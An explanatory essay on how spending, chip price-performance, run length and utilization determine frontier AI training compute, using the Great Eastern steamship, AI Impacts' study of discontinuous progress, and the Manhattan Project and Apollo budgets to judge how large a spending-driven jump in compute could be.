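# Spending surges and sudden jumps in the compute used to train frontier AI

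## How training compute depends on spending and chip prices

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to produce one AI model. For the largest models, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Chips improve much more slowly, and developers have made up most of the difference by spending more.

Chip progress depends on a whole industry, and no single buyer can speed it up much. But a rich company or a government can decide to multiply its budget within a year. Spending might therefore make compute jump even if hardware improves smoothly. Whether it can, and by how much, depends on how fast a backer can raise spending and what the extra money buys. Past and current projects, including a Victorian steamship, the atomic bomb and the present data-center boom, give some idea of both. Applying these examples to AI first requires knowing how dollars turn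 into compute.

### What a training run is

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a training run, thousands of chips pass trillions of words of text through the function, compare its prediction of each next word with the actual next word, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. This work consists of additions and multiplications, each of which is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, defines compute as the total arithmetic over the entire run, and says that training a large model usually costs tens of millions of dollars and can take months. This total is measured in FLOP, while computing speed is measured in FLOP per second.

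Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps the main public database of training compute. It lists OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP and GPT-4 of March 2023 at 2.1 × 10²⁵. Its largest entry is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, at 5 × 10²⁶. Developers seldom publish these numbers, so most are estimated from chip counts and training times. Even the records that Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* labels "confident" can be off by a factor of three in either direction.

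Developers want more compute because it has improved models with unusual regularity. The usual measure of a language model's error is its loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the words that come next. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.050, so ten times the compute reduces loss by only about 11 percent. This law became influential because it holds over many orders of magnitude, so a developer can measure small, cheap models and predict how a very expensive one will perform before paying for it.

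Over large ranges, lower loss appears strongly linked to a more useful model, though the link is not automatic. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes 80 to 90 percent of performance differences at the frontier to training compute, using a broad test of knowledge and reasoning and data in which frontier compute grew about 5,000-fold. Single increases in compute are less dependable, and a tenfold rise makes a better model likely but not certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical gains matched the scaling laws. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI policy news site Transformer, reports that assessors did not see Grok 4 as a great advance on smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

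### From dollars to FLOP

Four quantities fix the size of a training run:

**training compute = money spent on chips × price-performance × running time × utilization**

Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar of chips buys, in FLOP per second per dollar. Utilization is the fraction of the chips' theoretical top speed that the run achieves. It stays well below 1 because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. The dollars and seconds cancel, leaving FLOP.

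Take a developer who spends $1 billion on H100s, the Nvidia chip that dominated AI purchases in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI puts the price at $26,000 in 2025, so the money buys about 38,500 of them. The rated speed of one H100 is 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, the figure in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, which works out at 76 billion FLOP per second for each dollar. Let the chips run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at an assumed utilization of 40 percent:

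$1,000,000,000 × 76 billion × 8.64 million × 0.4 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about half the compute used to train Grok 4. A developer who trained with 16-bit numbers would get half as much, because the chip processes them at half the speed.

Doubling any of the four terms doubles the result, but some terms can grow much more than others. Utilization cannot pass 100 percent, so from 40 percent it can rise by a factor of 2.5 at most. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who waited for better chips and algorithms could start later and get a better result. From 100 days, running time can therefore grow by a factor of less than three. Price-performance depends on the progress of the whole industry. Only spending has no limit within the equation, so a sudden hundredfold rise would have to come mainly from more spending or from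 combining chips that have already been bought into one project.

### One run, one cluster, one company

The billion dollars in the example buys chips that the developer still owns after the 100-day run. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts only the value that the hardware loses during the run, which is the run's amortized cost. The paper assumes a loss of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or roughly 28 percent, to match the pace at which newer chips make old ones poor value. At that rate, the amortized cost of using a billion dollars' worth of new chips for 100 days is a little under $90 million.

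The gap was even wider for GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the final training run cost $40 million in amortized hardware and energy, while the hardware cost $800 million to acquire. They also found that chips make up only 44 percent of the amortized cost. Servers account for 29 percent, networking for 17 percent, and energy for most of the rest. A developer who spends $1 billion on chips can therefore expect to spend about another $1 billion on servers and networking, before paying for a building.

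Developers can use the same cluster for many training runs. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data center of late 2025 had the capacity for more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size every month. Developers use this capacity for larger runs, experiments and serving customers.

A company's capital expenditure, or capex, is broader still, because it covers everything long-lived that the company buys in a year, including several clusters, chips used to answer users' questions and never to train a frontier model, buildings, and power equipment. The capex behind a training run may not appear in the accounts of the company doing the training. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that Anthropic's computing bill was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. But cloud companies own virtually all of the capacity that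 Anthropic and OpenAI use, so the purchases count as the cloud companies' capex.

Comparing the cost of a training run with the capital cost of hardware creates false surges in spending. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the data center Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion. That is almost 900 times the $40 million cost of GPT-4's training run, but only 44 times the $800 million cost of its hardware. Even the smaller ratio overstates the increase, because the $35 billion pays for more than computing hardware.

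### How much of the growth is money

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on November 5, 2026, gives annual growth rates of 5× for frontier training compute, 3.5× for training cost, and 1.49× for chip performance per dollar. Amortized cost already includes running time, since a run that holds the same chips for twice as long costs twice as much. Multiplying the growth in cost by the growth in performance per dollar should therefore give the growth in compute, as long as utilization stays constant. The product of 3.5 and 1.49 is 5.2, close to the dashboard's figure of 5.

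Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and so they let one divide the growth into shares:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost | 3.5× | 1.25 | 76% |
| Price-performance | 1.49× | 0.40 | 24% |
| Both together | 5.2× | 1.65 | 100% |

Spending accounts for roughly three quarters of the growth in frontier training compute, so a developer with a constant budget would need about four years of chip progress to match one year of growth at the frontier.

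The three rates cover different periods. The 5× growth in compute is measured from 2020. The 1.49× growth in performance per dollar comes from Epoch AI's records of chip sales between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, in constant dollars, with a 90 percent interval of 1.36× to 1.66×. Performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The dashboard gives no period for the 3.5× growth in spending, which is also the figure most open to doubt. Cottier and colleagues fitted a trend to 45 frontier models released up to the end of 2023 and found that amortized cost had grown 2.4× a year since 2016, with a 95 percent interval of 2.0× to 3.1×. If spending grew at that rate while compute grew fivefold, spending would account for only 54 percent of the growth in compute.

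Part of the remainder would then come from gains that the 1.49× excludes. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations by the number of bits in each number, so its measure shows no improvement in price-performance when a developer switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic and gets twice the FLOP from the same chip. Such switches have produced an eightfold gain over ten years, according to Epoch AI's model database.

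Other evidence puts spending's share of compute growth closer to three quarters. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) divides fivefold annual compute growth by hardware growth of 1.4× and gets investment growth of 3.57× a year, but this infers spending from compute instead of measuring it independently. Dror Poleg's chart of Epoch's data is a better check. It shows the cost of the most expensive known training run rising about tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026. If the most expensive run known by then is Grok 4, compute rose 24-fold from GPT-4, and spending accounts for about 73 percent of that increase on a log scale. Three quarters is a fair working estimate, and about half is the lowest share the evidence supports.

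The compute trend itself is better established. In 2024 Epoch AI fitted it to all notable models, to the ten largest at each date, and to the top models of individual companies, and most of the fits for recent years showed growth of between 4× and 5× a year. Epoch also tested the trend by extrapolating from GPT-3 to the date of GPT-4, which gives 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 4× a year and 3 × 10²⁵ at 5×. GPT-4's estimated training compute is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

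### More chips, faster chips, longer runs

The same growth can also be divided by physical cause. For frontier models since 2018, Epoch AI found that the number of chips in a run grew 1.69× a year, the speed of each chip 1.41× and the length of the run 1.53×. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 41 percent of the combined growth from these three factors, faster chips for 27 percent and longer runs for 33 percent. Utilization may also have grown 1.1× a year, though only 22 models had usable data.

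The three causes affect spending differently. Using more chips requires a larger purchase. Faster chips also cost more each, though less per unit of speed. A longer run requires no new purchase. If the example cluster runs for 200 days instead of 100, the amortized cost doubles because the hardware loses twice as much value during the run, but the amount paid to Nvidia stays the same. Some of the growth in "spending" is therefore growth in how long training occupies chips that developers already own or rent.

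Run length has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If training compute grows fivefold a year, with better chips contributing 1.49× and longer runs 1.4×, then chip purchases contribute the remaining 2.4×. Cottier and colleagues measured the growth of acquisition costs directly, over an earlier period, and got 2.5×. The agreement is encouraging but partly luck, because the periods match poorly. Also, if run length had grown 1.4× a year in their data, amortized costs should have grown faster than acquisition costs, but the two rose at nearly the same rate.

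Longer training runs cannot keep adding to compute growth indefinitely. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach the nine-month limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, if chips improve 1.49× a year, purchases would have to grow almost 3.4× a year to keep training compute growing fivefold annually.

### Measuring a jump in years

A tenfold increase in the largest training run means one thing if it takes three years and another if it takes three months. To compare cases, one can convert the excess over the trend into time:

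**trend-equivalent years = ln(rise ÷ what the trend predicted) ÷ ln(annual growth)**

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and both the rise and the prediction cover the same period. Suppose the largest run grows 50-fold in a year in which the trend predicted fivefold growth. The excess is tenfold, and since ln 10 is 2.30 and ln 5 is 1.61, the jump equals 1.4 years of ordinary progress. If the true trend is anywhere from 4× to 6× a year, Epoch AI's 90 percent interval, the same rise equals between 1.8 and 1.2 years. Even the better estimates of training compute are uncertain by a factor of three, so a run that appears to be at twice the trend may not be above it at all.

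The choice of trend makes a far bigger difference. Measured against price-performance, which improves 1.49× a year, the same tenfold excess equals 5.8 years of growth. The fivefold baseline already includes spending that more than triples every year, so only growth beyond that extraordinary rate counts as a jump. The price-performance baseline holds spending flat, so all growth above it is attributed to spending.

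If a developer multiplies its spending on its largest training run by ten in a single year while chips improve at their usual rate, compute rises about 15-fold. That puts the developer almost six years ahead of where chip improvements alone would have taken it, and about eight months ahead of the trend of fivefold growth per year.

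## The Great Eastern: a record bought with an unusual budget

In January 1858 the British engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel floated the Great Eastern, a steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It displaced 32,160 tons, while the heaviest of the Royal Navy's ships of the line displaced 5,829. Some of the design was new, notably the double hull, but iron ships, steam engines and screw propellers were already in service. The main novelty was that private shareholders had agreed to pay for a single ship of that size.

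### Six times the size for six times the price

Brunel wanted a ship large enough to carry all its coal to Australia, because steamers on that route had to stop for fuel, which was slow and expensive. A ship's room for coal grows with its volume, while the resistance of the water grows more slowly, so a big enough ship could carry fuel for the whole voyage and still have space for cargo and thousands of passengers. In 1852 Brunel took the idea to the Eastern Steam Navigation Company, which had just lost the mail contract it was founded to win. According to History of the Atlantic Cable & Undersea Communications' *Great Eastern*, the chairman and several directors resigned after the board accepted the plan. Brunel and two allies found replacements and then placed 40,000 shares of £20 each with investors, a nominal capital of £800,000. The investors had paid in only £120,000 of this by December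 1853, when the shipbuilder John Scott Russell signed the contract.

Brunel had estimated that the Great Eastern would cost about £500,000. Russell bid £370,000, which Brunel thought far too low, and the final cost was £750,000, according to EBSCO's *Brunel's SS Great Eastern*. Brunel's previous ship, the Great Britain, had cost £117,000 and was the largest passenger ship in the world when it entered service in 1845. The Great Ocean Liners' *The Evolution of Size* lists the Great Britain at 3,270 gross tons, a measure of enclosed volume, and the Great Eastern at 18,915. The Great Eastern thus cost 6.4 times as much for 5.8 times the size, or about £40 a ton against £36. Shipbuilding had not become cheaper, so the extra size came entirely from the extra money. The cost multiple would be higher against an ordinary steamer of the 1850s, because the Great Britain was itself extravagant and ran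 two thirds over its budget.

The spending took years to produce a working ship. The company expected to have the hull and engines by October 1855. Russell had received £292,295 when he ran out of credit and stopped work in February 1856, with three quarters of the hull work still to do. The finished hull was too long to launch stern first, so Brunel had workmen push it sideways into the Thames with hydraulic presses. This took from November 3, 1857 to January 31, 1858 and cost £170,000, a third of Brunel's estimate for the entire ship. The company could not raise any more money from its shareholders. A second company bought the ship for £160,000 and fitted it out. The first Atlantic crossing began in June 1860, six and a half years after the contract.

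The Great Eastern had berths for 4,000 passengers. Grace's Guide, an encyclopedia of British industrial history, lists 35 paying passengers and 418 crew on that first crossing. By then the owners had switched the ship from the Australian route to the Atlantic, where other lines already ran frequent services and its ability to carry coal for a voyage around the world was worth little. Its size also made mishaps expensive. When it tore its outer hull on a rock near New York in 1862, no dry dock could hold it, and the repairs took three months and cost £70,000. A price war between two rival lines ended the business the following year. In 1864 the owners, with debts of more than £142,000, sold the ship for £25,000, a thirtieth of what it had cost and about a quarter of the value of its materials.

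The buyers did better, chartering the ship out to lay telegraph cable. In 1866 it laid the first transatlantic cable that lasted. Its last operators sold it for £16,000 in 1887, according to MaritimeQuest's *Great Eastern (1858)*, and it went for scrap two years later.

### How AI Impacts measured sudden jumps

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, brought the ship into debates about AI. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) looked for past technologies that had advanced abruptly, to judge how likely AI is to do the same. The researchers found candidates through their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public, then chose something measurable about each one and collected data on how it had changed over time.

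AI Impacts measured each new record by how many years early it arrived. Suppose the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and the trend was two units a year. A new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five years, so it is 95 years early. For trends that grow by a percentage, the same calculation uses logarithms and is equivalent to the trend-equivalent years in the previous section. AI Impacts calls a jump large if it is worth at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departs from it, which is a matter of judgment.

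The researchers examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of ten years or more, from 63 events. Ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. They include the Great Eastern and the first nuclear weapons, which were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per unit of weight.

The study is much better evidence that large jumps happen than of how often they happen. Of the 38 trends, 12 contain a large and robust jump, but that doesn't mean about a third of technologies jump like this, because the researchers picked trends that looked sudden. They describe their frequencies as something like an upper bound. The data also come from secondary sources of mixed quality, and the researchers expect many small errors.

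### Four hundred years ahead, or eleven

No long record of the world's largest ships was available, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) used the Royal Navy's largest warships instead. This is reasonable for the 1850s, because the Persia, the largest ship in the world three years before the Great Eastern, was only about 4 percent larger than the largest warship. The Great Eastern measured 22,990 tons, compared with the warship record of 3,759. Both figures use the tonnage measure of the time, which shipbuilders calculated from length and width.

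If warships grew exponentially, by a constant percentage each year, the Great Eastern was 416 years ahead of its time by tonnage and 407 by displacement. These numbers are large because the trend was slow, since a sixfold increase over 416 years is growth of only about 0.4 percent a year.

But the warship data do not follow an exponential curve well. Growth sped up as the ships got bigger, and AI Impacts found that a hyperbola fits better. On this curve, one divided by the cube of tonnage falls in a straight line and reaches zero in about 1869, when the predicted tonnage becomes infinite. A ship of any size launched in 1858 can therefore be at most 11 years early. A hyperbola that passes through the 1852 warship record and has its asymptote in 1869 reaches only about 4,600 tons by 1860, and it doesn't reach the Great Eastern's size until the last month before the asymptote. The Great Eastern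 therefore scores 11 years, almost the maximum possible, and a ship ten times larger would also have scored 11. When size is measured by displacement, the limit is 13 years.

Neither curve is a satisfactory baseline. Eleven warships between 1701 and 1867 count as jumps of ten years or more over the exponential trend, which suggests that the trend itself is wrong. The hyperbola fits without such exceptions, but it failed completely as a forecast, since shipbuilders kept launching ships smaller than the Great Eastern for another three decades.

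Other baselines give different estimates. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress* compared the lengths of passenger ships and put the jump at about 40 years. This number is lower because it comes from a different comparison, and it is roughly how long other liners took to catch up. Using length instead of volume doesn't explain the difference, because on an exponential trend it shrinks the jump and the usual growth in the same proportion, so the number of years stays the same. The table adds three simple calculations from recorded ship sizes.

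| Baseline | Growth a year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Warships, exponential curve (AI Impacts) | about 0.4% | 416 |
| Warships, growth between the records of 1804 and 1852 | 0.8% | about 210 |
| Liners, growth from the Great Britain (1845) to the Mauretania (1907) | 3.7% | 34 |
| Warships, hyperbola (AI Impacts) | rising without limit | 11 |
| Brunel's two earlier ships (1838 and 1845) | 13.6% | 0 |

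The last row projects the Great Eastern's size from Brunel's two earlier ships. The Great Western measured 1,340 gross tons, and the Great Britain measured 3,270 seven years later. Growth at the same percentage rate until 1859, when workers finished fitting out the Great Eastern, would have led to a ship of about 19,500 tons, slightly more than the Great Eastern's actual size. Two ships by one designer are too few to establish a trend, and the modest size of the Persia shows that the rest of the industry was not following it. Still, Brunel may have seen the Great Eastern as the next step after his earlier ships.

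I would put most weight on the estimates of 34 and 40 years, since they are based on the kind of ship the Great Eastern was, though they benefit from hindsight. For AI, it matters more that the length of a jump in years depends heavily on the speed of the trend. With training compute growing fivefold a year, a training run at six times the trend is only 1.1 years ahead. To be even ten years ahead, it would have to exceed the trend by a factor of nearly ten million, which no budget could achieve.

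### Records that money can buy

Other size records also seem to have depended on someone being willing to pay. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* describes how the height of the tallest structures rose from 5 meters to 13 over seven thousand years, until Egyptian builders put up the 62.5-meter Pyramid of Djoser in about 2650 BC. Four more pyramids raised the record to 146.5 meters within roughly a century. The George Washington Bridge of 1931 had a far longer main span than any earlier bridge. A crossing between New York City and New Jersey was exceptionally valuable, but a new theory of bridge design also helped by letting the engineers build a much thinner deck. The Burj Khalifa in Dubai, finished in 2009, was 90 years ahead of the trend for buildings but only about 30 years ahead of the trend for all freestanding structures. Engineers already knew how to build towers taller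 than any building, and the developer paid to fill that height with floors.

One way to recognize a record bought with an unusual budget is to ask whether ten times the budget would have broken it a few years earlier. For ship size in the 1850s, it clearly would have. For superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, it probably would not. Physicists understood the accepted theory to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin, and spending more on the usual metal alloys would not have changed that. Then in 1986 researchers found superconduction in an unexpected kind of ceramic, and the next year a related material worked above 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the previous rate.

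The distinction is not absolute, since money can only scale up what earlier discoveries have made possible. Wooden warships of about 335 feet were already straining at their seams, so no budget would have produced a wooden Great Eastern of 692 feet. Iron had raised the limit on length well before Brunel's shareholders paid for the first ship to come near it.

Training compute is a measure like ship size, because it rises almost in proportion to the number of chips a developer buys, provided that the power supply and the network between the chips keep up. The usefulness of the resulting model is a different kind of measure, and the AI Impacts data suggest that it is less likely to jump. Of the 88 jumps, 73 came from 16 trends in what the researchers call product features, which are desirable qualities, such as size, that are not the product's main purpose. Six trends came closer to measuring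 a product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton one person could process in a day, and they had only two jumps, neither of them large. Four overlapping measures of structure height account for at least 20 of the jumps, which exaggerates the contrast. The Great Eastern still fits the pattern, since it was six times the size of its rivals but never earned a return for the shareholders who paid to build it.

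Progress can also differ after the two kinds of jump. After the superconductor discoveries, the temperature record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, compared with 0.41 before. But no ship exceeded the Great Eastern in length until 1899, in gross tonnage until 1901 or in passenger capacity until 1913. The City of Paris of 1889 and the Kaiser Wilhelm der Grosse of 1897 were both smaller, at 10,499 and 14,349 gross tons. After the pyramids, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

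If a developer bought a sixfold jump in training compute while the rest of the industry kept growing fivefold a year, its lead would last a little over a year, not forty. The developer's next run might be no larger, however, because repeating the jump would require backers who had already paid for one sixfold increase to fund another.

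## The Manhattan Project and Apollo: how fast a government raised spending

The Great Eastern stalled when its shareholders refused to pay more, but a government can tax and borrow. The usual examples of how much a government can spend on a technology in a hurry are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and Apollo, which landed astronauts on the moon in 1969. In its most expensive year, each cost about 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces, but the two projects reached that level at different speeds.

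### From $15 million to $2 billion

American work on atomic fission began as a small research effort. The historian Wellerstein, in *The Manhattan Project*, estimates that the federal government spent about $15 million on it from 1939 through 1941. In 1944 the Army spent an average of $2.5 million a day, or $915 million over the year. Even if the whole $15 million was spent in 1941, annual spending rose 61-fold in three years.

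Running totals give a rough idea of the other years. The under secretary of war, Patterson (1945), in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, described telling a House subcommittee that February that the project had spent $1.2 billion. At the 1944 rate, about $100 million of this would have gone out since New Year, which leaves $1.1 billion at the end of 1944. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives $1.89 billion to the end of 1945. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) cites an estimate of $2.2 billion for 1942 to 1946. Subtracting each total from the next gives these estimates:

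| Calendar year | Spending | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1939–41 | $15 million in all | under 0.01% a year |
| 1942–43 | about $0.2 billion in all | about 0.05% a year |
| 1944 | $0.9 billion | 0.4% |
| 1945 | about $0.8 billion | about 0.35% |
| 1946 | about $0.3 billion | about 0.1% |

The 1942–43 figure is the least certain because it is what remains after accounting for the other totals. If Patterson's number was a month or two old, spending in those two years was closer to $0.3 billion and the 1945 figure should be lower. Most of the 1942–43 money must have been spent in 1943, since President Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants only in the last days of 1942. On that assumption, annual spending grew about ninefold or more over 1942 and 1943 together, then between threefold and sevenfold in 1944, and fell slightly in 1945.

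Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, wrote that the United States spent 1 percent of annual GDP on the bomb, while Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, put the peak at 0.4 percent. Carey's figure comes from a report, quoted in a footnote, that divides the project's three-year cost of $2 billion by the GDP of 1945 alone, which was $228 billion. The result is 0.88 percent, but no single year cost $2 billion. Spread over 1943 to 1945, the same money averages 0.3 percent of GDP a year. Spending peaked in 1944 at $915 million, or 0.41 percent of a GDP of about $225 billion, so Berg and Ho's figure is correct for the peak year. The Congressional Research Service also gives 0.4 percent but names 1946 as the peak, which cannot be right if only $0.3 billion was left to spend after 1945.

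### Apollo: eightfold in five years

Congress decided to fund Apollo in 1961, after the Soviet Union put the first human into space. NASA, the US space agency, already existed and was already growing. The federal budget's historical tables record the cash it paid out in each fiscal year, which then ran from July to June:

| Fiscal year | NASA spending | Change on previous year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
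| 1960 | $0.40 billion | | 0.07% |
| 1961 | $0.74 billion | 1.9× | 0.13% |
| 1962 | $1.26 billion | 1.7× | 0.21% |
| 1963 | $2.55 billion | 2.0× | 0.40% |
| 1964 | $4.17 billion | 1.6× | 0.61% |
| 1965 | $5.09 billion | 1.2× | 0.68% |
| 1966 | $5.93 billion | 1.2× | 0.73% |
| 1967 | $5.43 billion | 0.9× | 0.63% |
| 1968 | $4.72 billion | 0.9× | 0.50% |
| 1969 | $4.25 billion | 0.9× | 0.42% |

NASA's spending rose 5.6-fold in the three years after fiscal 1961, growing 1.7-fold in the first year, 2.0-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third. Apollo's budget rose faster, from $160 million in fiscal 1962 to $617 million in 1963 and $2.27 billion in 1964, though some of that rise may reflect changes in how NASA divided its accounts.

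The published peak shares of GDP for Apollo differ because they count different things. The Congressional Research Service's 0.4 percent covers only the $3.0 billion that went to Apollo in fiscal 1966. Carey's figure of about 0.5 percent is $4.5 billion of NASA appropriations divided by a GDP of $815 billion. Berg and Ho's 0.8 percent matches NASA's total cash spending, which was 0.76 percent of GDP for the fiscal year rather than the calendar year.

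Neither project's spending growth was remarkable compared with AI's. The cost of training frontier models has been rising about 3.5-fold a year, or 43-fold in three years. The Manhattan Project's spending grew at least 61-fold, but it started from a research budget of a few million dollars and was driven by a world war. NASA's spending never grew much more than twofold in any year of the 1960s.

Berg and Ho apply the peak shares of GDP to the US economy of mid-2025, about $30.5 trillion, and get $122 billion a year for the Manhattan Project and $244 billion for NASA. Adjusting only for prices gives far smaller numbers, because the economy has grown much faster than prices have. Wellerstein, for example, puts the bomb's entire wartime cost at $30 billion to $50 billion in today's money. The share of GDP is the better guide to what a country could afford to repeat. US technology companies already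 invest a larger share of GDP than either project took at its peak, so those peak shares are no longer an upper limit.

### How the money moved so fast

In 1942 a project could have money and still be unable to get pumps or copper, because the whole economy was producing for the war. The War Production Board, which controlled American industry, gave each program a priority rating that manufacturers had to follow when scheduling orders. The official history by the Manhattan District (1947), the Army unit that ran the Manhattan Project, lists the project's ratings as AA-3 in July 1942, AA-2X in March 1943 and AA-1 in July 1944. Officials kept the general rating level with that of other war construction to avoid attracting attention. The project's main advantage was its authority, granted in September 1942, to use the higher AAA rating for any order that needed it. The Board also issued hundreds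 of directives to individual manufacturers to keep the project's orders moving. According to the history, the project could not have succeeded without this priority.

The Manhattan Project needed high priority because it used so much labor, material and power. At its peak it employed over 125,000 people directly, and its site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used about 1 percent of the country's electricity. According to Wellerstein, the project was taking more than half of the Army's construction labor and steel in 1943.

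Congress knew little about what it was paying for. Patterson explained that the funds came from money voted to the Corps of Engineers, the Army's construction branch, and from an account called "Expediting Production". When that account ran short in February 1945, he asked the subcommittee in closed session to let the War Department move other money into it, and declined to answer several of its questions. The members did not object. One congressman, Albert Engel, threatened to demand an investigation when more than half of the project's eventual cost had already been spent. Patterson recommended showing him a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, had earlier persuaded Senator Harry Truman to drop a similar inquiry, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*.

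Secrecy also hid how far the early estimates fell short. The first formal estimate was $148 million for 1942 to 1944, about a fifteenth of the final $2.2 billion. A legislature voting on the whole project in advance might well have balked at that total. But secrecy cannot be essential to a surge, because Congress funded Apollo openly. The Congressional Research Service notes that both projects responded to a threat from abroad, had a single clear goal, and produced something the government itself would use. Federal energy research after the oil shocks of the 1970s, by contrast, had several competing goals and had to produce something private buyers wanted, and spending on it peaked at 0.1 percent of GDP.

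The Manhattan Project also inherited an organization used to spending on this scale. Leslie Groves, who took charge of the project in September 1942, had been helping to direct all Army construction. In his memoir, quoted in Isegoria's *It was much less than our total over-all spending in a normal week* (2025), Groves recalled that the project was expected to cost less than $100 million in total, which was less than his old office spent in an ordinary week. Even in 1944, its most expensive year, the project's spending averaged only about $18 million a week.

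Finally, the project pursued several methods at once without waiting to find out which would work. A uranium bomb needs uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it depends on the tiny difference in weight between the atoms. One method bent streams of charged uranium with magnets, and another forced uranium gas through a barrier with microscopic holes. A third avoided the separation by making plutonium, a different bomb fuel, in nuclear reactors. OSTI, the US Department of Energy's technical information office, records that Roosevelt's approval of December 28, 1942 covered plants for all three, along with facilities for heavy water, a backup material for the reactors. The magnetic and gas plants alone accounted for 52 percent of the project's cost. Choosing a single method would have saved a great deal of money,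 but the project could have lost years if that method had failed.

Neither of the two uranium methods could easily produce bomb-grade material alone, so engineers combined them and added a third plant that used heat. The heat plant raised the uranium-235 content from 0.72 to 0.86 percent, the gas plant raised it to 23 percent, and the magnets raised it to an average of 84 percent.

### Where more money did not help

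By the middle of 1944 the project was spending $100 million a month and was still in trouble at all its main plants. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the magnetic plant had operating problems, and nobody had yet made a barrier good enough for the gas plant, which risked becoming a very expensive plant that was of no use. The reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, did not have enough usable uranium fuel. More money could pay for more teams to work on these problems of materials and manufacturing technique, but it could not guarantee that any team would succeed by a given date.

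Haste caused some of the trouble. Managers had skipped the pilot plants in which engineers would normally test a process before building it at full size. Atomic Archive links that decision to repeated shutdowns and constant troubleshooting in the finished plants. Skipping the pilot plants was probably still quicker overall, but these problems used up part of the time saved in construction.

In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, itemized costs of about half a billion dollars and told Roosevelt that bombs were possible in the first half of 1945 but unlikely sooner. The Manhattan Project had spent more than twice that amount by the end of 1944, and it exploded its first bomb on July 16, 1945, about two weeks later than the period Bush had given. The extra spending may have prevented a longer delay, but it did not produce a bomb earlier than he had forecast.

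Apollo had a similar lag. NASA's spending peaked in fiscal 1966, and the first landing came in July 1969, after three years of falling budgets. The work left after the peak was largely assembly, testing and repair. A fire that killed three astronauts in January 1967 stopped crewed flights for more than a year and a half while engineers redesigned the spacecraft.

### How much of the bomb was money

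The atomic bomb was one of the most abrupt jumps in the history of technology. In April 1945, Groves estimated that each bomb would equal 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT (*Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, 1945). The bombs weighed about five tons each, so each was 1,000 to 4,000 times as powerful as its own weight of TNT. The best chemical explosives of the time were less than twice as powerful as TNT, so the jump was at least several hundredfold and probably a few thousandfold. AI Impacts estimates that the same jump was equivalent to about 7,000 years of progress.

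Even ten times the budget would not have produced an atomic bomb before the end of 1938, because physicists did not yet know that uranium atoms could split. The jump in explosive power was so large because splitting an atomic nucleus releases vastly more energy than rearranging the bonds between atoms. Chemical explosives only rearrange bonds, so no amount of spending on TNT could have closed that gap.

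Money had more to do with who built the bomb and when than with the size of the jump. By early 1940, scientists in France, Germany, Britain and the United States had all asked their governments to support research into military uses of fission. The German army reviewed the idea in early 1942, judged a weapon feasible, and turned it down as too slow, costly and risky for a war it expected to win soon. Britain had done some of the most important theoretical work but could not afford a full program while fighting for survival, according to the Department of Energy's *The Manhattan Project* (2010). Only the United States paid for the factories. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, with the help of stolen American designs, so American spending probably brought the first bomb forward by at least four years, which is a long time in a war but a very small part of the 7,000-year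 jump.

The project's accounts also show that designing the bombs cost far less than producing them. Wellerstein (2013) calculates in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that about 80 percent of the money went to plants for making bomb fuel, and only 4 percent to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Nearly three quarters of all spending went to building and equipping sites rather than running them. The United States had paid for an industry that could keep producing bombs, although by August 1945 it had made only enough fuel for three or four.

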